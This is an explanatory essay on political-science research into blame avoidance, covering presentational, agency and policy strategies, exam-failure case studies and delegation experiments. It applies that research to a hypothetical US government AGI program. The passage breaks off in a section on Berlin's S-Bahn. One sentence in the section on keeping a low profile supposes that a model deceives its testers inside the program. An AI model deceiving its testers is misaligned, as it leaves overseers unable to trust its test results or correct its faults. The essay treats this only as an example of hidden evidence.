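# Blame avoidance in government: presentational, agency and policy strategies, and what they would mean for a state AGI program

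## What officials fear, and what a state AGI program would be

Blame avoidance is what officials do to prevent, reduce or redirect blame, before or after something goes wrong. Political scientists have studied it as a distinct subject since the 1980s. Some look at how governments cut pensions and benefits without losing the next election, and others at how ministers, agencies and contractors behave around accidents, scandals and botched projects. A newer, still hypothetical case is a government program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Its officials would have good reason to think early about who would be blamed for an accident, because many experts consider the technology dangerous. The United States has no such program that the public knows of, so any claim about how its officials would behave is an inference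 from theory, comparable programs and current policy.

### The two parts of blame

Blame is the judgment that a harm was avoidable and that a particular person or body is responsible for it. Both parts of this judgment depend on what people perceive. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016), in *Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance*, argue that people who feel a loss blame someone for it only when they can also tell who was responsible.

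Suppose a rotten tree falls from a garden onto a parked car. The car's owner blames the neighbor who owns the garden, because anyone walking past could see for a year that the tree was dying. If a tree surgeon found that the wood was sound and that a freak gust had brought the tree down, the owner would have no reason to blame the neighbor, because ordinary care would not have prevented the damage. If the tree was rotten but the deeds showed that it stood on city land, the damage would still have been avoidable, but the city would be to blame instead of the neighbor. The car would be wrecked in either case. Only felling the tree in time would have saved it, and that would also have spared the neighbor the blame.

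Hinterleitner and Sager expect people to feel a loss more sharply when it is sudden and concentrated, when it touches values that most of the public shares, and when the press covers politics in an aggressive, personal style. Responsibility is easier to trace in a centralized state than in a federal one, and easier when few organizations took part. Their example of a hard case is a government project that runs late and over budget, where public and private partners shift blame among themselves and outsiders struggle to follow it. Officials are also easier to blame when they were personally involved, since a minister who settled the details herself can't credibly distance herself from the result.

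### Why avoiding blame comes first

In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, Weaver (1986) argued that politicians care mainly about avoiding blame for unpopular actions, and less about claiming credit for popular ones. He traced this to negativity bias, people's tendency to weigh losses and failures more heavily than equal gains and successes.

Suppose a reform makes six in ten voters $100 a year better off and the other four $100 a year worse off. Overall, voters gain. But if the bias makes them feel a loss twice as strongly as a gain, the four losers count as much as eight winners would, so a politician who wants to keep her seat leaves the reform alone.

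Blame can prevent re-election, end a civil service career, spoil a reputation or legacy, and deprive officials of the standing they need to get their policies through. Avoiding blame tends to come before everything else, even for officials with sincere aims, because they need that standing and have to stay in office to pursue them. Hinterleitner and Sager quote Weaver's observation that "those who fail to avoid blame are likely to find themselves unemployed."

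Weaver found that politicians give up discretion to avoid blame, even when keeping it would let them claim credit. The standard example is automatic indexing. A legislature that votes each year to raise pensions in line with prices can claim credit each time. If a formula raises them automatically, legislators lose most of that credit, but none of them has to openly refuse an increase in a year when money is short.

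Officials don't always act to avoid blame. They respond to the threat they perceive, and Hinterleitner and Sager allow that a government with a comfortable lead may push through an unpopular policy without feeling threatened. Motives are also hard to establish from outside. In a review of Christopher Hood's 2011 book *The Blame Game*, Boerbaitz raises this as an objection to the whole approach: an agency head who hands decisions to specialists may want to avoid blame or may think that specialists decide better, and the organization chart is the same in both cases.

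### Weaver's list and Hood's three types

Hood, a professor of government at Oxford, sorted blame avoidance into three types. Princeton University Press, which published his book *The Blame Game*, summarizes them as spin, the way organizations are structured, and standard operating routines.

A presentational strategy avoids blame through argument, timing, distraction, apology or silence. The neighbor with the fallen tree uses one if he tells the whole street how terrible the storm was. An agency strategy places formal responsibility with another unit, body, partner or contractor. ("Agency" here refers to who acts, so the body that takes over need not be a government agency.) The neighbor would have used one if, years earlier, he had made a gardening firm formally responsible for his trees. A policy strategy works through the choice of policies, rules and working routines. The neighbor would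 have used one if he had checked each tree against a printed list every spring and kept the sheets. The checks might also have prevented the damage to the car, if the list covered rot and he cut down any tree that failed.

Weaver's older list fits into this scheme, though loosely.

| Weaver's strategy | What the politician does | Closest of Hood's types |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda limitation | Keeps a costly issue from coming up for decision | Policy, or presentational where silence is enough |
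| Passing the buck | Leaves the painful decision to someone else | Agency |
| Scapegoating | Pins the failure on another person or body | Presentational, often with help from an earlier agency strategy |
| Jumping on the bandwagon | Drops an unpopular position and joins the popular side | Policy |
| Circling the wagons | Spreads a decision over as many policymakers as possible | Agency, though group decision-making is also a working routine |

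Scapegoating is the hardest strategy to place in Hood's categories. Publicly accusing a subordinate is an argument, so it is presentational, but the accusation is far more believable if the subordinate formally held the job, which is a matter of agency strategy. Automatic indexing, which Weaver treated as a surrender of discretion, is a policy strategy in Hood's terms.

Hood also distinguished the players in the blame game, whom Boerbaitz lists in four groups. At the top are officeholders and executives such as elected leaders, agency directors and company chiefs, whom Hood nicknamed "top bananas". Front-line staff, such as police officers, social workers and bus drivers, deal with the public directly. Between them are middle managers, along with auditors, inspectors and contractors. The fourth group is everyone outside government, from patients and prisoners to lobbyists and the press. Blame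 can travel up or down inside one organization, sideways between organizations, or in from the public. Skilled players present their moves as public-spirited, so onlookers often can't tell at the time who is playing, let alone who is winning.

Contractors belong to the middle group in this scheme. If a private AI laboratory worked for the government, officials above it could therefore pass blame down to it, and it could pass blame to the staff below it. Its chief executive would also be a top officeholder with a reputation to protect.

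### Before the event and after it

Officials practice anticipatory blame avoidance before a blameworthy event and reactive blame avoidance once blame has begun. Hinterleitner and Sager combine the two in a single model.

The model starts with an event, such as a prisoner on early release committing another crime. With probability *p*, the event becomes blameworthy, meaning that it reaches the political agenda and the justice minister has to take a position on it. If that happens, there is a probability *q* that the minister suffers for it, through resignation, demotion or a damaged reputation. The chance that a given event ends badly for her is therefore *p* × *q*.

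Before anything happens, she can try to change both numbers. Policy strategies lower *p*. She might apply the release rules more strictly, which would please voters and give critics less to object to in any individual case. Elsewhere officials lower *p* by spreading or postponing the burdens of a policy, or by settling a sensitive matter in private. In Switzerland, where economic integration with the European Union is contentious, scholars have noticed the government relying more on quiet agreements and indirect changes to national rules.

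Agency strategies mostly prepare for the second stage. If a commission of experts has recommended each release, the minister can point to it when a case goes wrong, even though she bears the political responsibility. Hinterleitner and Sager describe this as widening her choices in advance, because more people share the decision, each of them gets less blame, and more scapegoats are available.

These preparations require information about where the danger lies and formal authority, and officials often lack both. Blameworthy events regularly take them by surprise, and they need authority because a colleague who sees an unwelcome responsibility coming will resist it. ​A minister who has handed a decision to a commission also can't take much credit when it turns out well, and over the years these lost opportunities reduce her political capital. Hinterleitner and Sager therefore expect officials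 to invest most in protection in fields where crises are frequent and politics is heated. They expect independent regulators, public-private partnerships and automatic rules to be more common there.

Once the event has become blameworthy, the minister largely stops weighing the drawbacks of each strategy and uses whatever she can. She mostly has to rely on presentational strategies, since delegating responsibility the week after a scandal convinces nobody. She can justify the decision, dispute the facts, open an inquiry, propose a symbolic reform or demote someone. Her popularity, her party's backing and the arrangements she made beforehand matter a lot at this point. Hinterleitner and Sager doubt that skill will save her when the harm is plain and everyone can see who was in charge.

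Reactive blame avoidance is much easier to study than anticipatory blame avoidance because it happens in public. Claims about the anticipatory kind rest mostly on plausible reasoning. If a precaution against blame works perfectly, there is no scandal to observe. Fragmented agencies that shield a minister from blame may also have developed for unrelated reasons, so finding that they deflect blame doesn't show that anyone designed them to. Hinterleitner and Sager suggest comparing policy fields with different levels of blame risk, or tracing the history of a particular arrangement back to the people who chose it. Similarly, including an outside board or a contractor in the design of a future state AGI program would not prove that officials intended to avoid blame.

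### The forms a state AGI program could take

People who follow AI were already discussing a government AGI project before November 2024. That month, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress on relations with China, formally recommended that Congress establish a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. Much of the argument since then has been about whether the wartime atomic bomb project is the right model.

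*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) does not oppose a large national AGI effort, but it prefers the Apollo program to the Manhattan Project as a template. Martell had been the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer. Chessen and Martell estimate that both programs cost about 0.4 percent of US economic output a year, which would be around $100 billion today, but Apollo was public and civilian, while the Manhattan Project was secret, military and devoted to a single use. They fear that a secret AGI program would destroy public trust, and they cite nuclear power as a warning. They count 11 deaths from the industry in the United States over 70 years, yet the public turned against it, which they attribute to its association with weapons and the dread of invisible radiation. If they are right about the cause, an official in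 charge of AGI couldn't count on a good safety record to protect her from blame.

As of early December 2026, no public evidence showed that the US government owned or ran an AGI program. A classified program could exist without leaving a public trace, but as far as was publicly known, private companies were developing the most capable systems. "State AGI program" can mean a program that a government owns, runs or directs, and it could take at least three forms.

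The most centralized form of state AGI program is a single government-run project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how to make such a project less dangerous if Washington brings AGI development together under its direct control. It takes no position on whether that is likely or desirable. The line of responsibility would be comparatively short, because public employees or people under their command would train the systems, and a senior official would be in charge of them.

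In the second form, private laboratories work as contractors. The government sets the goal and pays, and a company does the research, either on its own premises or in a laboratory that the government owns and a company, university or consortium runs under contract. Companies might not be free to refuse. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, which allows the executive to control the distribution of scarce materials and facilities and to compel companies to accept national defense contracts. A government that used the act to take up most of the available computing power could in effect prevent anyone else from training a frontier model. That would come close to nationalization without a change of ownership, though she notes that lawyers and officials might well contest such a use, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

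In the third form, private firms keep their owners and staff but work under strong government direction. Officials approve large training runs, decide who may buy access, put inspectors in the laboratories or take seats on company boards. This may be the easiest form to reach, since a government could adopt it one measure at a time. It is hard to imagine a government buying out some of the companies that own leading laboratories, because their market values exceed a trillion dollars, and officials might get most of the security they want without owning anything.

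This form also has the vaguest boundary. Ordinary regulation turns into direction gradually, and observers could disagree for years about whether it had happened. The United States was far from state direction in 2025. A 2023 executive order had required companies training the largest models to tell the government about their plans and safety tests, but, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out, it never required them to run any particular test. The new administration revoked the order in January 2025.

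Hinterleitner and Sager's account of responsibility suggests that blame would be harder to place under the second and third forms than under the first. With contractors, an investigator would have to determine whether the government's instructions or the company's work was at fault. Under government direction, a company could say that officials had approved the training run, and the officials could reply that the company had built the model. This is a prediction from theory, and it could be wrong if a well-written contract or statute made clear who was responsible.

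### Less harm, or a different person to answer for it

Hinterleitner and Sager's model begins once there is an event to worry about, and it has no separate term for the probability of the harm itself. In a state AGI program, the public would care most about that probability.

In this invented example, a program has a 10 percent chance of a serious accident in a given year. An accident has a 50 percent chance of becoming a public scandal, and a scandal has a 40 percent chance of costing the program's director her job, so her own risk is 2 percent. She can halve that risk by giving a contractor formal responsibility for safety testing, if doing so lowers her chance of losing her job in a scandal to 20 percent. She can also halve it by delaying the next model until her engineers have fixed the faults behind half of the expected accidents. Both options reduce her risk to 1 percent, but only the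 delay reduces the risk of an accident that everyone else faces, from 10 percent to 5 percent.

The delay is risk reduction, which lowers the probability or severity of harm. The contract, in this example, is responsibility shifting, which changes who is held responsible but leaves the probability and severity of harm unchanged. Each of Hood's strategies can be judged by which of these it would do in a state AGI program. Some could do both. The contractor might test more thoroughly than the government's own staff did, and Boerbaitz reports Hood's view that an advisory board set up to deflect blame can still improve an organization's work. A strategy could also increase risk if it hid a fault that someone else would have caught.

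Fear of blame alone doesn't determine which option the director chooses, because the two have different drawbacks. With the contract, she would get less credit if the program succeeded. With the delay, the program would lose time, and because Congress had created it to win a race, she could expect to be blamed for losing.

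## Presentational strategies: argument, timing and silence

*Blame Avoidance in Government Communication* (Hansson, 2016) lists Hood's four groups of presentational strategies: winning the argument, drawing a line, changing the subject and keeping a low profile. The director of a state AGI program can still use them after an accident has become a scandal, by arguing, apologizing, waiting for a busier news day or saying nothing.

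### Winning the argument

Officials who try to win the argument dispute one of the two parts of blame. They may deny that there was any avoidable harm, or admit some and call it minor, and they may also attack their critics. If they can't deny the harm, they can offer an excuse, admitting that something bad happened but denying responsibility for it. Or they can offer a justification, accepting responsibility but denying that what they did was wrong. The neighbor with the rotten tree would be making an excuse if he said that the tree stood on city land, and offering a justification if he said that he had known about the rot but kept the tree because owls were nesting in it.

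Gordon Brown, then the British prime minister, used both an excuse and a justification in an October 2008 newspaper article that Hansson analyzes. Two days earlier, his government had announced up to £500 billion in loans and guarantees for the banks. Brown's excuse was that the turmoil had started in America and that nobody could have anticipated events there. He justified the rescue by writing that every family and business depended on the banking system.

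An official who has no good answer to a charge can respond to a different one. In January 2012 *The Times* reported that government departments had wasted more than £31 billion in two years. Francis Maude, the minister for the Cabinet Office, replied two days later that the government had saved £3.75 billion in ten months. Both figures could be right, but as Hansson points out, Maude didn't directly address the £31 billion.

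McGraw (1990), in *Avoiding Blame*, tested twelve excuses and justifications in an experiment. Participants learned that a fictional assemblyman had voted for a budget bill, and each reacted to three explanations he might give. Explanations that pointed to past or future outcomes were effective. McGraw compared this with evidence that voters judge a government both on its economic record and on what they expect from it next. She found no sign that reactions depended on the participants' party, ideology or sex. She conceded that hearing three explanations from the same man is artificial, but reported that the basic results held when each participant heard only one.

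An official can win the argument only while the facts are open to dispute. Hansson thinks denials of bad intent may work particularly well in government, because critics can rarely prove what an official meant. If the facts turn out to contradict the official, a denial can leave her worse off, since she may have to answer for it as well as for the harm.

After an accident in a state AGI program, officials would probably have plausible arguments of both kinds. The director could say that nobody yet understood such systems well enough to foresee the fault, and that the country would be in far more danger if a rival had reached AGI first. People often make a harm seem tolerable by comparing it with a hypothetical worst case. This comparison would be very hard to check because nobody can observe what would have happened if the rival had won.

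### Drawing a line

An official who draws a line apologizes early, before her critics have finished making their case. She admits the harm and at least some responsibility, hoping for sympathy and a quicker end to the story. This strategy needs an audience willing to treat the matter as closed. Hansson warns that superiors may take an apology as a confession and dismiss whoever made it, and that critics may respond with further demands. A contractor in a state AGI program might have another reason to keep quiet if an admission could help someone sue the company.

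### Changing the subject

Officials can also try to keep people from thinking about the harm, without disputing either part of blame. They might create a diversion, or release bad news during a public holiday or a big sports event. In Hinterleitner and Sager's model, these tactics would lower the chance that an event becomes blameworthy.

US presidents appear to do something similar with executive orders, which they can sign without a vote in Congress. Djourelova and Durante (2021) examined four decades of these orders and found that presidents were more likely to sign them on the eve of days when other important stories dominated the news and could crowd out coverage. *The Politics of Distraction*, a summary of the research from the Barcelona School of Economics, uses the eve of Hurricane Harvey in August 2017 as its introductory example.

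The pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence. It appeared only during divided government, when Congress is more likely to criticize a president for acting alone, and it came from the orders more likely to make the news and attract bad publicity. If busy news days and busy signing days coincided by chance, harmless orders would show the same pattern. This is good evidence that presidents choose their dates with the news in mind, but weaker evidence about how much criticism they escape by doing so.

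The strategy depends on having a distraction and the freedom to choose the date. A president can often delay an order for a week, but an exam authority has to publish results on the day it promised. If a state AGI program's model shut down a hospital's computers, the program's director couldn't choose when the news came out.

She could, however, try to postpone the argument about it by asking for an inquiry and declining to comment until the inquiry reported. The British call this kicking an issue into the long grass. *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2010) modeled how British governments decided whether to appoint commissions of inquiry after crises, and found that short-term blame avoidance, media attention and the government's popularity all strongly influenced the choice. But *Blame Avoidance and Crisis Inquiries* points out that a public and politically independent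 inquiry is itself a risk to anyone it might implicate.

### Keeping a low profile

Officials can keep a low profile by restricting information, staying silent, or using private threats and favors to influence what the press covers. People need to know both that harm occurred and who caused it before they can assign blame, so officials can avoid blame by hiding either. They can also word official documents to leave out who caused a problem, as in Hansson's example, "the problem occurred."

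This works only for people who control the evidence. A school can't keep quiet about missing grades when the pupils have the certificates. A state AGI program would probably control much more of the evidence, at least for accidents inside its own buildings. If a model deceived its testers there, no outsider would have a document proving it, and officials might be able to classify the records.

### Two exam failures, day by day

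In *Fighting Fires in Testing Times*, Hood, Jennings and colleagues (2007) tried to measure whether presentational strategies work by studying two failures of British school exams that threatened teenagers' chances of getting into university.

In the summer of 2000, missing or incomplete data affected the results of 16,748 of about 147,000 candidates in Scotland. The country had just merged two exam boards into the Scottish Qualifications Authority, introduced a new qualification and installed a new computer system. In England in 2002, critics alleged that the heads of the exam boards had moved grade boundaries too far, perhaps to answer complaints that the exams were getting easier. Fewer candidates had wrong grades than officials first estimated, but the English education minister, Estelle Morris, still resigned. In Scotland, one minister apologized and stayed, and another moved to a different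 department in a reshuffle.

For each country, Hood and colleagues collected the exam stories that six newspapers published over roughly 100 days, 431 in Scotland and 231 in England. They graded each story on a five-step "blame thermometer." At the lowest step, coverage was favorable or the press took little interest. At the highest, even the government's usual supporters had turned on it and critics were demanding resignations. The researchers measured each day's blame by the number of stories and how hostile they were, and classified the public responses of ministers and exam officials.

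They expected a "staged retreat." An official would start by denying that there was a problem, because without a problem there can be no blame. When she could no longer deny it, she would admit the problem but deny responsibility, by accusing someone else or leaving the question to an inquiry. She would accept responsibility only if the pressure continued.

Ministers followed this sequence loosely. In both countries they announced inquiries before they denied anything, and in Scotland a denial was barely possible because the grades were plainly missing. Ministers admitted both the problem and their responsibility 14 days after the controversy began in Scotland and 18 days after it began in England. The Scottish Qualifications Authority combined the first and last stages of the sequence. Its chief executive resigned on the third day, while it was still issuing reassurances, which left ministers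 with nobody obvious to dismiss when the story continued. From about the fourth week, the authority's responses came closer to a staged retreat. In England, news that fewer students than expected had been affected led to new denials three months after results day.

To estimate the effect of each response, Hood and colleagues had to allow for the way stories grow and fade on their own. Put simply, their model works like this:

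*blame today = average + φ × (blame yesterday − average) + effect of yesterday's response + chance*

Here φ is the share of yesterday's unusual blame that carries over to today. It was 0.86 in England and 0.58 in Scotland. If blame in England was 50 points above average on a Monday, the model would predict that it would be 43 points above average on Tuesday. If it was only 13 points above, the 30-point difference would be the model's estimate of the effect of the minister's response on Monday, apart from whatever could be due to chance.

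None of the ministers' main responses in Scotland had a detectable effect on the next day's blame, but seven of the twelve in England did. These are the seven, along with Morris's resignation.

| Day after results | What the English education minister did | Estimated effect on the next day's blame |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | Denied responsibility and refused an independent inquiry | +29 |
| 36 | Refused to reissue grades, ordered some re-marking and denied interfering | +34 |
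| 37 | Promised a remedy and launched an independent inquiry | −38 |
| 39 | Denied interfering and blamed the exam regulator | −44 |
| 40 | Denied involvement and offered to disclose minutes | −9 |
| 46 | Counter-attacked after complaints from the regulator's sacked head | −28 |
| 63 | Promised a remedy again, with financial help for universities | −16 |
| 71 | Resigned and accepted full responsibility | None detected |

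Hood and colleagues note that four of the five calming responses, all but the counter-attack on day 46, included an apology on behalf of the organization or a practical step to put things right. But blame rose after the re-marking on day 36, which was also a practical step. Denials came before both the largest increase and the largest fall in blame. On day 37 the minister both promised a remedy and launched an inquiry, so nobody can tell which helped, if either did.

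A more basic problem is that each estimate depends on a single day's newspapers, so the effect attributed to the minister includes anything else that moved coverage that day, such as a rival story or a new leak. Hood and colleagues are cautious about claiming cause and effect when so much was happening at once. They also had to make some difficult judgments when they classified the responses.

A simpler comparison in their data is weaker evidence for responding than it seems. When the English minister responded, blame was lower the next day 50 percent of the time, against 2 percent when she didn't. But on most of the days when she did nothing, blame barely changed, probably because there was little of it to begin with. She had a reason to respond on the bad days, and a very bad day is likely to be followed by a better one anyway.

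Hood, Jennings and Copeland (2015), in *Reactivity, staged retreat and efficacy in blame avoidance*, applied similar methods to four political scandals in four advanced democracies. Here the officeholders faced blame for their own conduct. They tended to respond actively when blame was high, which supports the doubt about comparing days of action with days of silence. They also retreated in stages to some extent. Only their personal statements had a systematic effect on the next day's blame.

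That finding might not carry over to an accident in a government program. In a personal scandal, the officeholder is the subject of the story and often the only person who can explain what happened. The director of an AGI program would be speaking about a machine other people built, and reporters could also question the engineers and contractors.

Press coverage is a useful measure because researchers can follow it day by day, and it shows what officials faced at the time instead of what they remember later. But it doesn't measure what the public thought. Hansson describes British political reporting as strongly adversarial and partisan, so some newspapers might have attacked a minister whatever she said. Calmer coverage also doesn't mean her job is safe, since her party or the legislature may still want her to go. Hood and colleagues suggest that ministers may appoint inquiries more to hold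 off legislative committees and auditors than to quiet the press, and next-day coverage wouldn't capture that benefit. It would also miss the cases where a low profile works best, when officials keep a harm out of the news.

In England, the head of OCR, the exam board that had issued most of the disputed grades, kept a fairly low profile. OCR responded on far fewer days than the Scottish authority did, and its head never accepted personal responsibility and kept his job. Silence may have had little to do with his keeping it, because OCR was not formally a public body and the minister had no legal power to dismiss him.

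### When an executive accepts the blame

Survey experiments give a more direct view of public opinion. Miller and Reeves (2022), in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, ran some of theirs with a nationally representative panel of Americans and others with people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Respondents read about a crisis, either simplified or taken from real life. The researchers randomly varied whether the elected executive accepted the blame or shifted it to others, and included a control group. They then asked respondents whether they approved of the executive, whether they would vote for him or her, and how they rated the executive's leadership.

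Miller and Reeves found that executives who accepted blame kept more support than those who deflected it. Deflecting blame either did not change how people judged them or made those judgments worse. The result held after Miller and Reeves accounted for the severity of the crisis and respondents' party. They think accepting blame works because it makes an executive look like a better leader, and their statistical analysis is consistent with this. That explanation is less certain than the main result, because they could randomly assign the executive's statement but not what people thought of the executive's leadership.

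Yet ministers take two weeks or more to do what the public seems to prefer. Perhaps they are wrong about what the public wants. But a minister also has to worry about her party, her prime minister and sometimes the courts, none of which appear in the experiment. In the first days of a crisis, she may not know how much harm she would be accepting blame for. Survey respondents also read her statement only once, without seeing the opposition quote it against her for a month or a second set of documents arrive the following week.

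A politician can accept blame and stay in office, or accept it by resigning. In Miller and Reeves's experiments, respondents judged an executive who might still ask for their vote. Morris resigned, and the press was no kinder the next day than the model predicted. An early statement from a minister who intended to stay and fix the grades might have worked better, but the Scottish case offers little support for that, because the minister who apologized there on days 13 and 14 also said he would stay to fix the problems, with no detectable effect on coverage.

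If voters reacted as Miller and Reeves's respondents did, a president might gain from taking responsibility for an accident in a state AGI program. The program's director might not, because her job would depend on her superiors rather than on voters. Her superiors might find it convenient to accept her confession and then replace her.

### What happens to the harm

Presentational strategies usually do not directly change how likely or severe harm is. In Scotland, the minister's apology did not supply the missing grades. An AI model with a dangerous fault would be just as dangerous whether the director excused the fault, justified it or announced it on Christmas Eve.

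The argument over blame can still have useful effects. In England, the dispute led to a regrading exercise that covered 91,525 candidates and raised the overall grades of 1,945, and 168 became eligible to switch to their first-choice university. In Scotland, it led to two parliamentary inquiries and a published report on what had gone wrong. Some of this might have happened anyway, but ministers would have been under less pressure to order it without the argument over who was at fault.

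Hansson reports that Hood judges presentational strategies by whether they draw citizens into a serious argument about officials' choices and make it clearer where the fault lies. Hood therefore considers winning the argument broadly good, even though officials do it to protect themselves. To defend their decisions, officials have to explain them, which lets other people learn how the service works and check what the officials said. Hood considers changing the subject and keeping a low profile bad. Drawing on Hood's work, Hansson adds that hiding problems can keep an organization from learning from its mistakes, and so raise the risk of further harm.

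In a state AGI program, the choice between argument and silence would affect safety as well as politics. If the director had to defend a failed model in public, she would have to explain which tests it had passed and why she had relied on them, and engineers elsewhere might recognize the same weakness in their own systems. If she kept the accident secret, engineers at other laboratories could go on using the same tests without knowing that those tests had failed once. But rules that force officials to be open can backfire, so compelling her to publish more wouldn't necessarily produce a better explanation.

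## Agency strategies: giving responsibility to someone else

An agency strategy has to be in place before trouble starts. In both exam failures, a separate organization stood between the minister and the schools. The chief executive of Scotland's exam authority could shield ministers for a while by resigning, because the authority was already formally in charge of the exams.

An official can delegate work to a public body, hire a contractor, or share it among partners. She can also reorganize and move staff so often that whoever made a decision has left by the time it goes wrong. Each of these reduces her control somewhat, and blame may come back to her anyway, which Hood calls "blame reversion."

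### Arm's-length bodies

An arm's-length body is a public organization run by its own managers, without day-to-day direction from ministers or department heads. If a transport minister turns her railway department into one, she stops setting the timetable and deciding which trains to repair first. She usually still controls the budget, appoints the board, and agrees with the new body on how many trains must run. The chief executive is free to run the railway, but also has to explain delays to reporters.

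The minister can lose her protection by interfering, because she is then personally involved again. She can also lose it if the budget was plainly too small. The chief executive has his own reputation to protect and can say publicly that the budget was too small, which would be much harder for a civil servant in her department.

Denmark made this change in 1999, when it turned Danish State Railways (DSB) into an independent public company with its own board. The government wanted DSB to operate on market terms, away from daily politics. Between 1995 and 2007, three national newspapers published 2,425 negative articles about DSB and 925 positive ones. Among the negative articles that held anyone responsible, 64 percent mainly blamed DSB and 7 percent the transport minister. The minister got the main credit in only 2.5 percent of the positive articles.

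Those figures are weaker evidence for delegation than they seem, because the newspapers did not blame the minister less often after 1999. They held the minister mainly responsible in 5.5 percent of articles before the change and 6.6 percent after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The public had long seen DSB as a separate organization, so a new legal form may have made little difference to how journalists saw it.

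The protection also became less reliable when the minister most needed it. After 1999, unlike before, newspapers tended to blame the minister in a larger share of negative articles when they published more of them, though the correlation was weak (0.21). Perhaps independence made DSB less loyal. In 2002, after the private company Arriva won a contract to run trains that DSB had operated, DSB and the minister publicly accused each other of cheating and unequal treatment.

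Norway's hospital reform of 2002 reduced how much newspapers blamed the central authorities for problems in health care. Mortensen (2013), in *Public sector reform and blame avoidance effects*, found this by comparing more than 1,200 newspaper articles on health care from before and after the reform. The effect took time to appear, but it was substantial and remained when Mortensen changed the statistical model.

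Central government got less of the blame after the reform, even though the reform had transferred the hospitals from the counties to central government ownership. The reform had also put the hospitals under health enterprises with their own boards and managers. The fall in blame would make sense if journalists look for whoever runs a hospital and pay less attention to who owns it.

Another explanation is that the reform removed some of the people who blamed the government. Mortensen (2012), in *It's the Central Government's Fault*, examined nearly 500 public statements by elected regional officials in Denmark. When they defended unpopular health cuts, they most often blamed central government. Norway's county politicians had similar reasons to complain, and the managers who replaced them may have complained less in public. The Norwegian study compares one country before and after a single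 reform, so other changes in those years could also have contributed.

If appointed managers pass less blame upward than elected politicians, a president who wanted to avoid blame for an AGI accident would do better to give responsibility for the program to an appointed board than to a council of state governors. The governors would have their own voters and little reason to protect the president. A board might also be less willing to report bad news, but the Danish and Norwegian coverage can't show whether it would be.

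### Contractors

An official who signs a contract gives up the right to change her instructions whenever she likes. If she wants something the contract doesn't cover, she has to negotiate and probably pay more. The contractor accepts a price, a schedule and a standard of quality, and risks losing money or being sued if it falls short. People can still blame the official because she chose the contractor and agreed to the terms.

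Hiring a private contractor may not transfer legal responsibility. In *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure*, James, Jilke and colleagues note that American courts have frequently treated public tasks performed by private contractors as "state action." Citizens might still blame politicians less once they know that a private firm did the work, and James and colleagues tested this with 1,000 people in England.

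Participants imagined living in Normaltown, where elected local politicians used taxes to pay for street maintenance. They saw three photographs of badly damaged streets and rated the quality at 8.57 on average, on a scale from 0 to 100, so nearly everyone agreed that the service had failed. Each participant then read one of four randomly assigned descriptions of the service, presented as information from the local government's website, with 250 people in each group. Finally, they rated how much the politicians were to blame for things such as the budget and the state of the streets.

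| What participants read about daily management | Average blame of politicians, 0–100 | Compared with management by politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.4 | 5.2 lower |
| A unit inside the local government managed it | 76.4 | 4.2 lower |
| A private company managed it under contract | 77.9 | 2.7 lower, which could be chance |
| The politicians managed it | 80.6 | Not applicable |

Delegation to a unit inside the local government reduced blame compared with direct management by politicians. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.5 to 7.8 points. But delegation did not reduce blame compared with telling people nothing. So a politician whose voters don't know who repairs the streets would gain nothing by telling them that a separate unit does it.

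The clearest result was that politicians hurt themselves by taking charge. James and colleagues infer that voters may blame mayors more for failed storm preparations if the mayors made a show of managing them. A president who announced that she was personally running an AGI program would take a similar risk.

All these effects are small. The 4.2-point reduction is about a fifth of the standard deviation, the usual measure of how much answers vary. Even the least-blamed politicians scored 75 out of 100. James and colleagues argue that a modest reduction can still matter, because people tend to complain or vote in protest only when they are very dissatisfied.

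They conclude that delegation to public managers worked and contracting did not. This fairly reports which results were statistically significant, but it suggests a bigger difference between the two arrangements than the data support. Blame was only 1.5 points higher with the private company than with the public unit, and the standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in that difference, was about 1.85 points. Contracting might have protected politicians as well as the public unit did, or not at all.

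This makes it less surprising that a later replication found a different result. *A cross‐cultural replication of “citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure”* (Walker, James and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with 3,600 participants in the original Western setting, Hong Kong and South Korea. This time contracting out did reduce blame. The effects were typically weaker in East Asia, which the researchers had expected because of cultural differences.

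A larger sample can detect an effect that a smaller one misses, so the two experiments may have been measuring much the same effect. Attitudes toward private companies could also have mattered. James and colleagues cite a survey in which 40 percent of people were concerned about private companies' involvement in public services, compared with 27 percent for charities and voluntary organizations. English politicians and contractors had also had well-publicized arguments over who had caused various failures. Some participants may therefore have blamed politicians for hiring a company at all.

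This would make the contractor's reputation important for a state AGI program. A university that people trusted might take more of the blame than a company already seen as reckless, because choosing the company would itself look like a mistake. The US government has long hired both universities and companies to run its nuclear weapons laboratories.

### Partnerships

In a partnership, several organizations share the work and none can make all the important decisions alone. Each gives up some freedom to act and accepts some exposure to blame, but each can blame the others. Voters are less likely to punish governments for a poor economy where executive power is dispersed, according to research that James and colleagues cite.

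The blame doesn't necessarily divide according to what each partner did. Malhotra and Kuo (2008), cited by James and colleagues, found that party labels and job titles affected whom people blamed for Hurricane Katrina's damage in New Orleans. People tended to blame officials from the party they opposed. If an official spreads responsibility widely, people may therefore blame her or her opponents along party lines, whatever an investigation finds.

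Blame and financial risk can also fall on different parties. In 2001, Britain's Labour government sought private partners to renovate the London Underground, and two consortia formed companies, Metronet and Tube Lines, to do the work. The government expected to pay about £17 billion over fifteen years. It hoped that private management would save money and that the partners would carry more of the risk. But it had also given the consortia large loan guarantees, so the public sector still carried much of the risk when Metronet went bankrupt in 2007. The argument that followed did not force the government to stop using private partners in public services.

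### The Berlin S-Bahn in 2009

Berlin's S-Bahn, the city's suburban rail network, had four main roles divided among different organizations.

| Role | Who held it | What they controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Deutsche Bahn, the national railway company, which the federal government owned | Investment and profit targets |
| Operator | S-Bahn Berlin GmbH, a Deutsche Bahn subsidiary | Maintenance and daily service |
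| Customer | The states of Berlin and Brandenburg | The service contract and its payments |
| Safety supervisor | The Federal Railway Authority | Safety requirements and permission to run the trains |

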